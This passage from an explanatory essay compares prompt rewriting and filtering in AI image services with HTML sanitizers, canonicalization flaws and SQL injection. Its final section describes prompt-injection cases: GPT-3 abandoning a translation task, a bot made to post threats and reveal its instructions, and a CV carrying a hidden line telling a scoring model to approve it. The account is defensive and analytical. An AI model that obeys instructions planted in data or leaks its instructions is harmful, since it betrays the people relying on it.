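The user cannot see that rule. An image of a Black founding father might result from a phrase the rewriter added, from the generator's training or from chance, and each cause would call for a different response. The user could delete an added phrase, but only after seeing the rewritten prompt, which some developer services return. Gemini did not show it. The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) quoted the programmer John Carmack, who wanted companies to publish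 such instructions and "proudly stand behind their vision". Outsiders could then find a bad rule sooner, but a user still wouldn't know whether the rewriter had applied it to a particular picture.

### Why providers add attributes anyway

Without intervention, generators tend to depict a narrow range of people. Robertson cites a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" produced only white and almost only male figures, while "a person at social services" produced what looked like people of colour. A provider that does nothing is therefore still choosing who appears, and Google's users live all over the world. Platformer also argues that a chatbot rarely knows what kind of person a user wants, so offering several makes it more likely that one will suit.

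Two years after users accused Google of erasing white people, image generators still showed a skew towards them. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) made 3,200 images with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four neutral prompts, including "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of each model's images showed people whom the analysis classed as white. Google's model favoured women and OpenAI's favoured men. Balestri used the models through cloud services for developers and treated them as black boxes, so the study can't show what the Gemini app would have drawn or whether either company altered the prompts.

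Hidden additions can make a picture false, and they silently override a user who had a particular person in mind. They can also defeat their own purpose, since a picture of a Senate full of women of colour in the 1800s hides the discrimination that kept them out, as Robertson observed. Adding an attribute to the prompt can also change more than the person it describes, as OpenAI found with over-grounding in DALL·E 3.

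Putting a language model in front of a generator does not necessarily reduce skew. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that image systems that use a language model to interpret the prompt followed prompts more closely than older systems but showed more demographic bias. The language model's standing instructions were part of the cause, because they led it to add assumptions about people to neutral requests. Without those instructions, the language model produced text with far fewer demographic terms.

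According to McKay, Adobe instead based the default on the region in a user's profile and let any ethnicity named in the prompt override it. That may suit an open request better than one worldwide mixture, but it doesn't help with a request for a medieval king, whose ancestry has nothing to do with where the user lives. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, which the people at Google probably hadn't had the resources to do in time.

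### Measuring historical errors

For *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a test from 756 groups of people in historical events, such as the participants in a particular battle or congress. GPT-4o proposed the events and used Wikipedia to label the races or genders present. Two people checked a sample and found about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers could not include Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating pictures of people, so they tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, an open generator.

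For race, a classifier sorted every face in an image into one of seven groups. The score is the share of the seven groups that the image correctly includes or omits.

| Prompt given to DALL·E 3 | Correct racial groups | Excess groups per image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With a phrase asking for diversity | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Same phrase, plus step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 1.5 |
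| Same phrase, plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

(The last column converts the published divergence scores into a number of groups.) The plain request did poorly too, but OpenAI's own rewriting was probably active in that condition, and a single misclassified face can add a group that isn't there. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the absolute values. Asking for diversity made the result about eight points worse. Having a language model reason about the request first recovered nearly all of that without looking anything up, which suggests that the model already had most of the relevant history but hadn't used it. Looking up the facts did better than the plain request, but it adds a search to every picture and depends on Wikipedia covering the event.

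OpenAI published its own test in March 2025, in the addendum on GPT-4o's image generator. The test used prompts whose wording implies a single answer without stating it, such as "the founding fathers" or "a stereotypical Indian person", and measured how often the people in the pictures had the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and 4o image generation scored 97%. The test excluded prompts that state an attribute outright, because OpenAI wants the model to follow those even when the result is historically false. These scores are much higher than those of Wan and colleagues partly because OpenAI used only cases with no expected variation, whereas many real events involved several groups. OpenAI did not give the number of prompts, and it considers the test saturated, meaning the test can no longer distinguish between good models.

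A system that never varies people could still score high on this test if most of the expected answers matched its default. The addendum's figures for open prompts make that unlikely here. On requests for an individual such as "a doctor", the share of people classed as white fell from 90% with DALL·E 3 to 67% with 4o image generation, and the share of prompts that produced more than one race over 20 attempts rose from 52% to 85%, though 79% of the individuals were still men. OpenAI got more variety on open requests while reducing errors on those with a settled answer, so the two aims need not conflict. The addendum does not separate the effect of prompt rewriting from that of the new generator.

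Some historical errors have nothing to do with diversity rules. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) collected 30,000 images of everyday activities in different periods from three diffusion models and found anachronisms, stereotyped period styles and implausible mixtures of people. A provider without any diversity instructions would still need to check its generator's historical accuracy.

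## Rewriting in Microsoft's and Google's developer services

People outside Google could not see the text that Gemini sent to its image generator, which is partly why the cause of its mistakes stayed in dispute. Companies that built products on Microsoft's or Google's cloud had more information, because both providers documented a rewriting step for developers. Microsoft put its rewriter in front of every DALL·E 3 request on Azure and called it essential for "responsible and high-quality generations". Google presented its rewriter only as a way to get better pictures, switched it on by default and let developers switch it off.

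### One request in each service

A developer sends Azure a prompt, such as one for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline, and sets the number and size of the images. Microsoft wrote that prompt transformation applied "by default" to all requests, but described no setting for turning it off. The rewriter steered prompts away from harmful content, public figures, and film studios' characters and artwork. Microsoft's sample response contains the "revised_prompt" field and two sets of filter results but not the original prompt, so developers need to keep a copy of the original if they want to compare the two.

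Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes the equivalent step for Imagen on Vertex AI, Google's developer platform. The "enhancePrompt" setting, which controls rewriting, is true by default. The page's example is an 18-word request for two pictures of "a raccoon wearing formal clothes, wearing a top hat", painted in oils in the style of Van Gogh. The rewriter produces a separate prompt for each picture, one of 129 words and one of 141. In one, the raccoon sits in a finely tailored tuxedo, and in the other it wears a suit with a black jacket and the composition emphasizes its proud posture. The developer gets the rewritten prompts with the pictures only if the original request has fewer than 30 words.

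Google's web console also has a "Help me write" button, which shows the rewritten prompt before an image is generated. The user can edit or accept it.

For video, Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes a similar tool, in which Gemini adds details such as camera movements and sound effects. The sample code turns rewriting off and requests a five-second video of "a cat reading a book", leaving almost every other detail to the generator. A separate setting in the same code forbids pictures of people, so a developer can turn off the rewriter and keep that restriction.

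### What still operates in late 2026

Azure no longer offers DALL·E 3. A moderator on Microsoft's forum, answering Nico (2026) in *Confirmation on DALL·E 3 retirement timeline and extension policy (Azure OpenAI)*, gave 18 February 2026 as the retirement date, with a possible six-month extension for existing customers. Any extension would have ended in August. By 12 March, a volunteer answering Herr92 (2026) on the same forum treated the model as gone. OpenAI's GPT Image models replaced it, and three of them (gpt-image-1-mini, gpt-image-1.5 and gpt-image-2) have retirement dates after early December on Microsoft's mid-2026 schedule.

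OpenAI's own service still has the "revised_prompt" field. OpenAI's *Image generation* describes two routes for developers, who can send a prompt directly to an image model or to a chat model that calls the image model as a tool. On the second route, the chat model revises the prompt and the developer can read the revision. OpenAI lists options for size, quality, file format and background, but none for turning the revision off, so a developer who wants to keep the original wording apparently has to use the direct route.

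Google has shut down the models for which it documented a rewriter. Veo 2 shut down on 30 June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation. Firebase, Google's app-development platform, warned in *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* that all Imagen models would shut down as early as 17 August. A developer's forum post, *Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 publisher models return 404*, describes "not found" errors from Imagen in a new project where Gemini's image generation worked, which is consistent with a shutdown.

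It is unclear whether Google still rewrites prompts for Veo 3.1, the current version. Google Cloud's *Generate videos from text prompts* does not list "enhancePrompt" among the settings for Veo 3.1. But Vercel, whose software connects developers to many companies' models, still lists the setting for Google's video service, with a default of true. Runware, a reseller, tells customers that enhancement is always active on Veo 3 and that they cannot disable it. If Runware is right, Google made video prompt rewriting mandatory while its documentation covered only the optional version.

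| Service | Stated purpose of rewriting | Off switch | Developer sees the new text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 on Azure | Safety and quality | None documented | Yes | Retired |
| Imagen 3 and 4 on Vertex AI | Quality | Yes | For prompts under 30 words | Past the announced shutdown date |
| Veo 2 on Vertex AI | Quality | Yes | For prompts under 30 words | Shut down |
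| OpenAI's image tool, called through a chat model | Performance | None documented | Yes | Operating |

In Google's newer models, reasoning may now serve some of the rewriter's purpose. Firebase recommends replacing the standard Imagen 4 model with a Gemini image model set to high thinking, and the fast version with the same Gemini model set to minimal thinking. Gemini Omni, a video model, returns a summary of its thoughts along with the video. In one of Google Cloud's sample responses, a 21-token request leads to 218 tokens (word fragments) of thinking. Developers can read the summary, but it isn't necessarily the description that guided the video, so it is harder to compare with the request than a rewritten prompt would be.

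### When the customer can turn rewriting off

If customers can disable a step, the provider has to meet its safety target without it. Google appears to have allowed for this. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI video generation prompt guide* describes separate safety filters that block prompts violating Google's rules. Imagen could also withhold individual pictures and give a reason, so a request for four might return three. Google documented no link between these checks and "enhancePrompt".

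Rewriting can affect safety even when nobody designed it to, because it changes what the generator draws. Suppose 2% of requests lead to a violating picture without rewriting and 1% with it, and the output check catches 90% of those pictures. Violating pictures then get through on 0.2% of requests with rewriting off and 0.1% with it on. If one request in twenty has rewriting off, the overall rate is 0.105%, and a provider that looks only at this average will hardly notice that the rate doubles when rewriting is off. The people who turn rewriting off also differ from other users. Most are probably professionals with long, precise prompts, but someone trying to get a violating picture with a particular wording has the same reason to turn it off. The provider needs to test each setting separately, using the kinds of requests that people send with it.

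Mandatory rewriting avoids this problem but disadvantages developers who write careful prompts. Google Cloud warned that rewriting complex prompts could give undesirable results on Imagen 4 Fast and told developers to turn it off in such cases. Microsoft documented no way for Azure customers to do the same. Even mandatory rewriting can be limited by the request, because a language model determines how much to change and the request can influence the result. Jahani and colleagues suppressed most of DALL·E 3's rewriting for their experiment. A provider that relies on a mandatory rewriter therefore still needs filters and output checks.

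A provider could also split rewriting into required safety edits and optional quality edits. Developers could then refuse added details, such as the sunset and the Space Needle, but not the removal of a public figure's name. Microsoft's single set of instructions was simpler and needed only one model call, but customers had to accept the embellishment along with the safety edits.

### Which text the filter reads

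Azure's content filter checked the rewritten text, which follows the web security rule of checking after the last transformation. Microsoft did not specify whether a filter also checked the developer's original prompt. The sample response has a field called "prompt_filter_results", but that name could refer to either version. Google's instructions for its two rewriters don't mention filtering. Google promises to block violating prompts, but it also doesn't specify whether it checks the original.

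If a user asks for a picture of a named senator taking a bribe and the rewriter changes the name to "a politician", a filter that checks only the rewritten text will allow it as a generic scene of corruption. The generator may still draw the senator from the remaining clues. Checking only the original text can catch the name but not anything the rewriter adds.

Checking both versions closes these gaps but creates other problems. If a filter blocks the original because of the name, the rewriter can't repair the request, and a user who would have accepted an anonymous politician gets nothing. Using two checks can also increase false alarms. If each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, together they block up to 2%.

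It might be better to decide whether to block a request based on the rewritten text, and pass the original prompt to the output check. The check could then test whether the finished picture looks like that senator, which is easier than looking for every public figure and uses information that the rewriter would otherwise discard.

### A different rewrite each time

Google's rewriter, like Microsoft's, varies its output, as the two raccoons show. A harmless result from one rewrite is therefore weak evidence about the next. Let *u*(*r*) be the chance that the generator makes a violating picture from a rewritten text *r*. The chance for the original request *p* is then an average over everything the rewriter might write:

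P(violating picture | *p*) = Σ P(*R*(*p*) = *r*) × *u*(*r*)

The same average violation rate can have different causes. If every rewrite carries a 1% risk, a filter may find nothing unusual in the text, and only an output check will help. If one rewrite in a hundred always produces a violating picture and the rest never do, a filter on the rewritten text could remove the whole problem. Testers can tell these cases apart only by sending the same request many times and saving every rewrite.

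Variation also makes ordinary faults hard to investigate. If a customer complains about a picture and the developer resends the request, the rewriter may word the prompt differently and the new picture may be fine. Veo accepts a seed, a number that makes the generator repeat its random choices, but Google doesn't specify whether the seed also applies to the rewriter.

Google's off switch lets developers get consistent input more reliably. They can save a rewrite they like and resend it with "enhancePrompt" set to false. On Azure, the rewriter would have processed the saved text again. A provider could instead store each rewrite and reuse it whenever the same request arrived. Failures would then be repeatable and easier to fix, but everyone who sent that request would get the same bad rewrite until someone fixed it.

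### Showing developers the rewritten text

Much of what outsiders know about DALL·E 3's rewriter, including the findings of Baum and Villasenor and of Alsudais, comes from the text it returned. A developer who can see the rewritten text can audit everyday traffic in a similar way, looking for missing names, added nationalities or a changed number of people. If the rewriter keeps making the same mistake, the developer can reword the app's requests.

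The rewritten text also helps people trying to get around the rules, because it shows them whether the rewriter removed a detail or the generator failed to draw it. They can't be sure of that from the picture alone. This helps them more when a service relies on its rewriter for safety. By that reasoning, Microsoft had more reason than Google to hide its rewrites, yet Microsoft documented no length limit on the rewrites it returned, while Google withheld those of longer prompts.

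Google's 30-word limit hides the rewritten text from the developers who most need to see it, because longer prompts contain more details that a rewriter can lose. The limit is also confusing. One Japanese developer, writing in *Googleの画像生成AI「Imagen3」のプロンプト強化の効果とは?* (2025), took it to mean that Google rewrites only prompts under 30 words, whereas Google Cloud describes a limit on returning the rewritten text. Even for short prompts, Google returns the rewrite only with the picture, so a developer may never see the rewrite if the filter withholds the picture.

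Vertex AI developers could also study the rewriter by running the same prompts, of any length, with "enhancePrompt" on and off and comparing the pictures. Azure customers could read the rewrites but had no documented way to run this comparison. A service that offered both the rewritten text and a way to turn rewriting off for every request would be much easier to audit than either.

The case for showing developers the text is stronger than the case for hiding it. Hiding the text gives weak protection, because a person probing the system still sees the pictures, and users have already extracted what appear to be DALL·E 3's instructions. Providers can also deal with persistent misuse in other ways. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google introduced anonymized labels on 11 November 2026 that let app companies identify the user behind each Gemini or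 Veo request. Google can then act against one user instead of suspending a whole project. OpenAI asks developers for a similar identifier.

Developers still have to decide what to show their own users. A design tool should probably show the full rewritten prompt and let people edit it. In a children's drawing app, a short notice that the app changed the request may be enough.

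## Web sanitizers: when the checker and the browser read the same text differently

Azure rewrote a prompt first and filtered it afterwards. Web engineers would recognize this order from years of trouble with HTML sanitizers. Most of the HTML code that describes a web page controls structure and appearance, such as headings, links and pictures, but some of it can make the browser run a program. An HTML sanitizer takes HTML from an outsider, removes whatever could run a program and keeps the rest. Like a prompt rewriter, it passes its result to another program that interprets the text in its own way.

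### Cleaning other people's HTML

An email service has to show messages with bold type, links and pictures. If a message also contains a program and the service copies it into its own page, the recipient's browser runs the program as if the email service had written it. This is called cross-site scripting (XSS). According to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026), an attacker can then monitor what the user does on the site and keep stealing data until someone fixes the flaw. XSS has ranked among the top three web vulnerabilities for nearly a decade.

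A site that needs only plain text can avoid the problem by escaping every special character, so that the browser displays it instead of interpreting it. Sanitizers are for sites that need to keep some formatting, much as prompt rewriters are for services whose operators would rather generate some image than refuse the request.

According to *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024), a study of sanitizers that run on web servers, a sanitizer first parses the text by finding where each tag begins and ends and building a tree of the page's elements. It then removes or rewrites the dangerous branches and turns the tree back into text. In Mozilla's example, a heading contains a few words and an image with a program attached, and the sanitizer keeps the heading and the words but drops the whole image.

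The website then inserts the cleaned text, *t*, into a page, where the browser parses it again. Let *S*(*t*) be the tree that the sanitizer's parser would build from *t*, and *B*(*t*) the tree that the browser builds. The sanitizer can ensure that *S*(*t*) contains no program, but the user is safe only if *B*(*t*) contains none. A parsing difference occurs when the two trees differ, and an attacker needs only one that hides a program from the sanitizer.

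### Text that changes after cleaning

In 2006, a user reported an odd fault in a browser's print preview. The next year, Hasegawa found that the browser altered a page's code while preparing the preview, which could turn harmless text into a running program. Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues (2013) showed in *mXSS Attacks* that this bug belonged to a broader class of attacks, which they called mutation-based XSS. They described seven types, six of them new, and found that the class affected all three major browser families.

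The cause was an optimization in how browsers turn a page back into text. A browser holds a page in memory as a tree, and when a script asks for part of the page as text, the browser generates new text that can differ from the original. Internet Explorer 8, for example, capitalized tag names, dropped an empty attribute and replaced coded characters with plain ones. Such changes are usually harmless, but some moved the boundary between quoted text and code, so text that had been inert ran as code when the browser parsed the new version. The sanitizer had checked the original text, which contained nothing to remove.

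Webmail was especially exposed. A malicious message could pass the server's sanitizer and appear harmlessly on the recipient's screen. But if the recipient clicked "Reply", the webmail program copied the message into an editing box, and the copying changed the text. Heiderich and colleagues found the flaw in almost every webmail service they analysed, including Hotmail and Yahoo! Mail. Every sanitizer they analysed was also vulnerable at the time. About a third of the 10,000 most popular sites used the browser feature involved, but the researchers could not say how many websites were at risk, because the feature is dangerous only when the text comes from an outsider.

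To block these attacks completely, a sanitizer on the server would have had to simulate the changes that three browser families made, while leaving harmless messages alone. Heiderich and colleagues therefore put most of their effort into getting browser makers to fix the problem in the browsers. They also wrote an 820-byte script that made the browser write out its pages in a stricter format. On a laptop, the script raised the loading time of a typical email from 316 to 349 milliseconds.

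The problem continued after those fixes. SonarSource's *mXSS the vulnerability hiding in your code* reports that attacks of this class have bypassed sanitizers including the popular DOMPurify, and have affected applications including Google Search.

The sanitizer's parser can also misread HTML from the start. *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* tested 11 server-side sanitizers in five programming languages on automatically generated HTML fragments that were deliberately hard to parse. The test program bypassed nine of them, and all 11 removed harmless input. The results show that making a sanitizer stricter is a poor remedy, because a program that misreads its input can let attacks through and damage harmless text at the same time. They don't show how often sanitizers fail on ordinary text, since the test used only difficult fragments.

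Some web developers write their own sanitizers, which tend to depend on where the cleaned text will go. In *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild*, Klein, Barber and colleagues (2022) automatically generated attacks against 51.3% of the vulnerable sanitizers they found. Most of the sanitizers they studied would not have prevented XSS if reused in a slightly different context. A prompt rewriter may depend on its generator in the same way. A description that one generator draws as a generic plumber may produce a famous video-game character in another, so a provider that changes generators has to retest its rewriter.

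### One character, several encodings

Programs can also parse single characters differently. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. Web addresses can replace a character with a numerical code. Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters in the world's writing systems, also includes circled letters, which some programs convert to ordinary letters.

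The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* describes what can go wrong when a "gatekeeper" checks incoming text and the programs behind it assume that the text is safe. (The consortium has not maintained the report since 2014, and newer standards replace parts of it, but this explanation still holds.) Suppose the gatekeeper looks for the lowercase word "delete", and a later program converts all text to lowercase. "DELETE" passes the check and then becomes "delete". The consortium warns that less obvious conversions have the same effect. For instance, a program converting text to an older character set that lacks a circled "e" may substitute a plain one.

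MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this mistake as "validate before canonicalize", where canonicalizing means converting an input to one standard form. In the example in MITRE's *CWE-180*, a program approves any file path that begins with a permitted folder and only then works out where the path leads. A path can begin with the permitted folder and then include a step up to the folder above, so the program approves a file it should have refused.

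Microsoft made an error of this kind in IIS, its web server software. IIS was supposed to give visitors only the files in a website's own folders, and it rejected addresses that pointed outside them. But the CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal* (2000) reported that IIS accepted such an address if the sender encoded part of it with certain Unicode characters, which let visitors run programs on the server. Microsoft (2000) attributed the flaw to a "canonicalization error" and pointed customers to a patch it had released two months earlier for a different problem. Many evidently didn't install it, since the Nimda worm was still trying to exploit the flaw in September 2001 (CERT Coordination Center, 2001).

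The patch made IIS treat the malformed address as invalid instead of trying to repair it. The Unicode Consortium also removed the underlying ambiguity in UTF-8, the most common way of storing text on the web. The definition of UTF-8 had allowed programs to accept needlessly long codes for a character as well as the proper short one, and the consortium changed it to forbid this.

Microsoft also recommended keeping web folders on a different drive from the operating system. The flaw did not let anyone reach another drive, so the separation limited the damage even if IIS misread the address. An output check protects an image service in a similar way, because it inspects the picture and doesn't depend on how any program read the prompt.

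### Convert first, then check

MITRE's remedy is to decode the input and convert it to the program's standard form before checking it, and never to decode it twice, because a second decoding can create something dangerous after the check. In symbols, a canonicalization function *c* should satisfy two conditions:

*c*(*c*(*x*)) = *c*(*x*), and *c*(*x*) = *c*(*y*) whenever *x* and *y* mean the same thing to the program that will use them.

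The system checks the standard form, *c*(*x*), and passes on that same text. If it passed on the original *x* instead, the later program could still read it differently than the checker read *c*(*x*).

A prompt rewriter does some of this work. A language model can usually understand a request in capitals, unusual letters or another language, and it normally answers in ordinary prose (in English, for DALL·E 3). A filter that reads the rewritten text therefore has to recognize far fewer variants of each word. This is an advantage over filtering alone, and a by-product of writing a better prompt.

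But the same ability weakens any filter that reads only the user's original message. If the filter misses a word in an unusual encoding and the rewriter understands it, the service has checked the text before canonicalizing it, as IIS did. A provider can reduce the risk by using ordinary software to convert the characters to a standard form before the filter and the rewriter read them.

Rewording a prompt doesn't remove all unusual text, because some text has to be copied exactly. If someone orders a birthday banner, the rewriter has to copy the name into the prompt as they typed it, including any unusual characters. A careful provider would extract the words meant to appear in the picture and check them separately.

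Conversion can also damage legitimate text. In Persian, one invisible character distinguishes a word that means "names" from one that means "a letter", so a service that deletes all invisible characters would misspell some Persian captions. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) uses this example to explain why a blanket ban is too crude, and allows the character in limited contexts. The standard, which the consortium updated in August 2026, restricts characters in identifiers such as web addresses but leaves them available for general text, which includes most of what people type into an image service.

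A rewriter also fails both mathematical conditions. If it processes its own output, it will usually change the text again, and two requests with the same meaning may lead to quite different prompts. If the model always chose its most likely next word, the same request would produce the same prompt, but a small change of phrasing could still produce a different one. A provider that has tested one wording of a request therefore knows less about the other wordings than a web developer who has tested one encoding of an address and converts all the others to it.

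The web rule about order is easier to apply. The last text check should read exactly what the generator will receive, after any software has translated it, shortened it or added a phrase about style. Shortening is easy to overlook. The text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion accepts only 77 tokens, including two markers, and software often drops the rest. A filter that reads all of a 200-word prompt may base its decision on words that have no effect on the picture. It may also approve a prompt whose opening is harmless only in the context of the dropped part.

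### Keep what is known to be safe

The simplest way to clean text is to delete every string on a forbidden list, but deleting text can create a new forbidden string by joining the text on either side. The same thing can happen after the check. If a later program removes a stray character from the middle of a forbidden word, the word forms after the checker has run. The Unicode Consortium therefore advises programs to replace anything they can't convert with a visible replacement character, so that the text on either side doesn't join.

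A list of forbidden strings also has to be complete, and it becomes outdated whenever browsers add a feature that can run code. An incomplete list of permitted elements is safer, because the sanitizer removes anything not on it. The sanitizer now built into browsers accepts either kind of list, and OpenReplay's *HTML Sanitizer API overview* (2026) recommends the list of permitted elements as generally safer.

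Most prompt rewriting, including DALL·E 3's, works more like a list of forbidden things. A language model is unlikely to join two fragments by accident because it composes whole sentences, but a list of forbidden things can't cover every visual synonym.

A provider could instead have the rewriter fill in a form and let ordinary software assemble the prompt. Suppose a drawing app for children offers 40 animals, 30 places and 25 activities. That makes 30,000 combinations, few enough for the provider to generate a picture of each and have a classifier inspect them before launch. The app could still accept free text, with the rewriter choosing the nearest entry on each list. A child who asked for a dragon might get a lizard, but no word outside the lists could reach the generator.

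This wouldn't suit a general service, where people ask for things that aren't on any list. A looser form could help with part of the problem. If the rewriter had to record the number of people in a scene separately, a few lines of code could compare that number with a count taken from the original request, and catch a rewrite that added two humans to a kingdom of potatoes.

Permitted HTML elements are also easier to combine safely than permitted words. If a sanitizer allows only headings, paragraphs and bold type, and the browser parses its output correctly, no combination of them will run a program. But "a man asleep on a table" and "a person holding a blade over him" describe an operation if the setting is a hospital and suggest violence if it is a cellar. Checking each word of a prompt against an approved list therefore doesn't show whether the picture will be acceptable.

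### Let the browser do the cleaning

The most thorough way to avoid parsing differences is to use only one parser. A typical library returns a cleaned string that the developer inserts into the page, which the browser then parses again. *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, by Braun, one of the engineers behind the browsers' new Sanitizer API, explains why the API's main function doesn't return a string. The developer gives "setHTML" the untrusted text and the place where it should appear. The browser parses the text into a tree for that place, removes the dangerous parts and inserts the rest.

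In the earlier notation, there is no *t*, because nothing turns the tree back into text between cleaning and display. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* lists avoiding double parsing as one of the design's aims. Another aim is to make the context clear, because the same HTML can produce different trees in different parts of a page, and most libraries clean it without information about where it will go.

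The protection covers only text that goes through this function. A developer who later copies part of the page with an older method could bring back the original problem. Mozilla suggests combining the API with Trusted Types, a browser feature that can permit "setHTML" and block unsafe ways of inserting HTML.

Until 2026, developers needed a third-party library to sanitize HTML (Braun, 2025, *Intent to ship*). Firefox 148 became the first browser to ship the standardized Sanitizer API, on 24 February 2026. By August, web.dev listed support in Chrome 146 and Edge 146 but none in Safari. Web Platform DX's feature tracker page, *Sanitizer API*, lists only Firefox and rates availability as limited, but it is probably out of date, since OpenReplay also reports support in Chrome 146. The API is now part of the HTML standard, but a site with many iPhone visitors still needs a library as a fallback.

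For an image service, the equivalent is to put the safety measure inside the generator, as InGuard does, so that no separate program has to predict how the generator will interpret the prompt. But a browser can identify exactly which parts of its tree can run code, because the HTML standard defines those elements and attributes. A generator's internal values have no labelled place for a senator's face or a suggestive pose, so a check there has to rely on another trained model, which makes mistakes of its own.

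### Why a sentence is harder than HTML

The HTML standard specifies step by step how a browser should parse a page, even one full of errors. If a sanitizer builds a different tree, developers can show that it is wrong, fix it and add a test. Nine of the 11 sanitizers in the 2024 study still failed, which suggests that predicting how another program will parse a page is hard even with written rules.

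An image generator has such rules only for its first step, in which software divides the prompt into tokens, and a filter could reproduce that step exactly. The rest depends on billions of learned weights and some random noise. No document specifies which face should appear when a prompt asks for "a well-respected elderly politician", so nobody can identify a bug by comparing the picture with a standard. The same prompt may also produce something else when the provider trains a new generator.

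A web engineer can compare two parse trees once and get a definite answer. For a rewritten prompt *r*, the nearest equivalent of a parsing difference is a case where the filter allows *r* but *u*(*r*), the chance that the generator makes a violating picture from it, is higher than the provider will tolerate. To be 95% confident that a single prompt meets a limit of one violation in 1,000, the provider would need about 3,000 pictures in a row without a violation (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). It can't generate that many for every prompt, so it has to sample many prompts and accept less certainty about each.

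Failure also has different consequences for web sanitizers and prompt rewriters. A single XSS flaw can work against every visitor who uses the affected browser, and the attacker chooses the text. A sanitizer that removed half of all dangerous programs would be nearly useless, because attackers would use the other half. In the test by He and colleagues, rewriting roughly halved the number of recognizable copyrighted characters. That reduction is useful when most people who get an unwanted picture didn't try to get one, and when an output check can catch some of the remaining characters.

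The benefit shrinks when someone deliberately searches for prompts that get past the rewriter and shares them, though the person who types such a prompt is usually the one who receives the picture. The risk is most like XSS when a stranger's text enters the prompt and someone else receives the result. Even then, a sanitizer has an advantage over a rewriting model because it parses the text as data and never follows it as a request.

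## Injection: when the text to be cleaned contains instructions

Database programmers also faced the problem of outsiders' text turning into commands, and they found a fix that works. Websites commonly query their databases in a language called SQL. A shop's program might look up a customer's balance by pasting the name the visitor typed between single quotation marks in a query. The name O'Brien breaks this query, because the database reads the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and treats "Brien" as part of the command. Someone who types valid SQL after the apostrophe may get the database to run it, which is called SQL injection.

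### How databases keep commands and data apart

The obvious repair is escaping, in which the program marks every dangerous character so that the database treats it as an ordinary part of the name. This works only if the program and the database agree on where each character begins and ends. MySQL's *Bug #8378 String escaped incorrectly with client character set 'gbk'* records a May 2006 security fix for a server that misread escaped text in encodings that use several bytes per character. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* reported that four of its escaping functions could fail on text with invalid encoding if a program passed the result to PostgreSQL's command-line tool. Both failures were parsing differences like those that defeat HTML sanitizers, even though the makers of each database had written its escaping functions.

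The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, strongly discourages escaping and recommends prepared statements instead. With a prepared statement, the program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, then sends the name separately.

Let *q* be the command with its placeholder and *x* the visitor's text. When a program pastes the two together, the database parses the combined text, so *x* can change the structure of the command. With a prepared statement, the database parses *q* alone and then puts *x* in the placeholder. O'Brien gets his balance, and if an attacker enters SQL, the database searches for a customer with that text as a name.

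In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), the US agencies CISA and the FBI call sanitizing "brittle" and hard to enforce at scale, and say that prepared statements can eliminate the whole class of flaw. MySQL has offered prepared statements since 2004, but they protect only the queries in which developers use them. The agencies issued the alert because attackers had still been able to use SQL injection against a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organizations.

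A placeholder can hold a value, such as a name, but not part of the command, such as the sort order. For those parts, OWASP recommends letting the visitor choose only from options already written in the program. Prepared statements also don't block harmful values. If a visitor enters another customer's number, the database will return that customer's balance unless something else checks the visitor's permissions.

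### Why language models have no equivalent

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained a different instruction. Adding a warning about such tricks to the prompt didn't help. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem prompt injection after SQL injection, because developers were pasting users' text into prompts just as they had once pasted it into SQL queries. Within days, people were getting a recruitment company's Twitter bot to post threats and reveal its instructions.

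Willison hoped that OpenAI would offer something like a prepared statement, with one input for the instructions and another for the data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had two such inputs and still followed instructions in the data. In April 2023, Willison added that truly separating the two looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were built.

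The difficulty is that a language model receives a single sequence of tokens and repeatedly predicts the next one. If *I* is the developer's instructions and *x* the outside text, the model computes

P(next token | *I* followed by *x*)

and every token in *x* can affect the result. A developer may send *I* and *x* in separate fields, but the software joins them into one sequence with markers in between. Training can make a model much less likely to follow instructions that come after a data marker, but this is a learned tendency, and it can fail on unfamiliar text. A database has finished working out the command before *x* arrives.

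In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection can mislead developers into expecting a similar fix. David C's article for the centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. For example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. He advises developers to reduce both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, and to avoid using a language model where the remaining risk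 is unacceptable.

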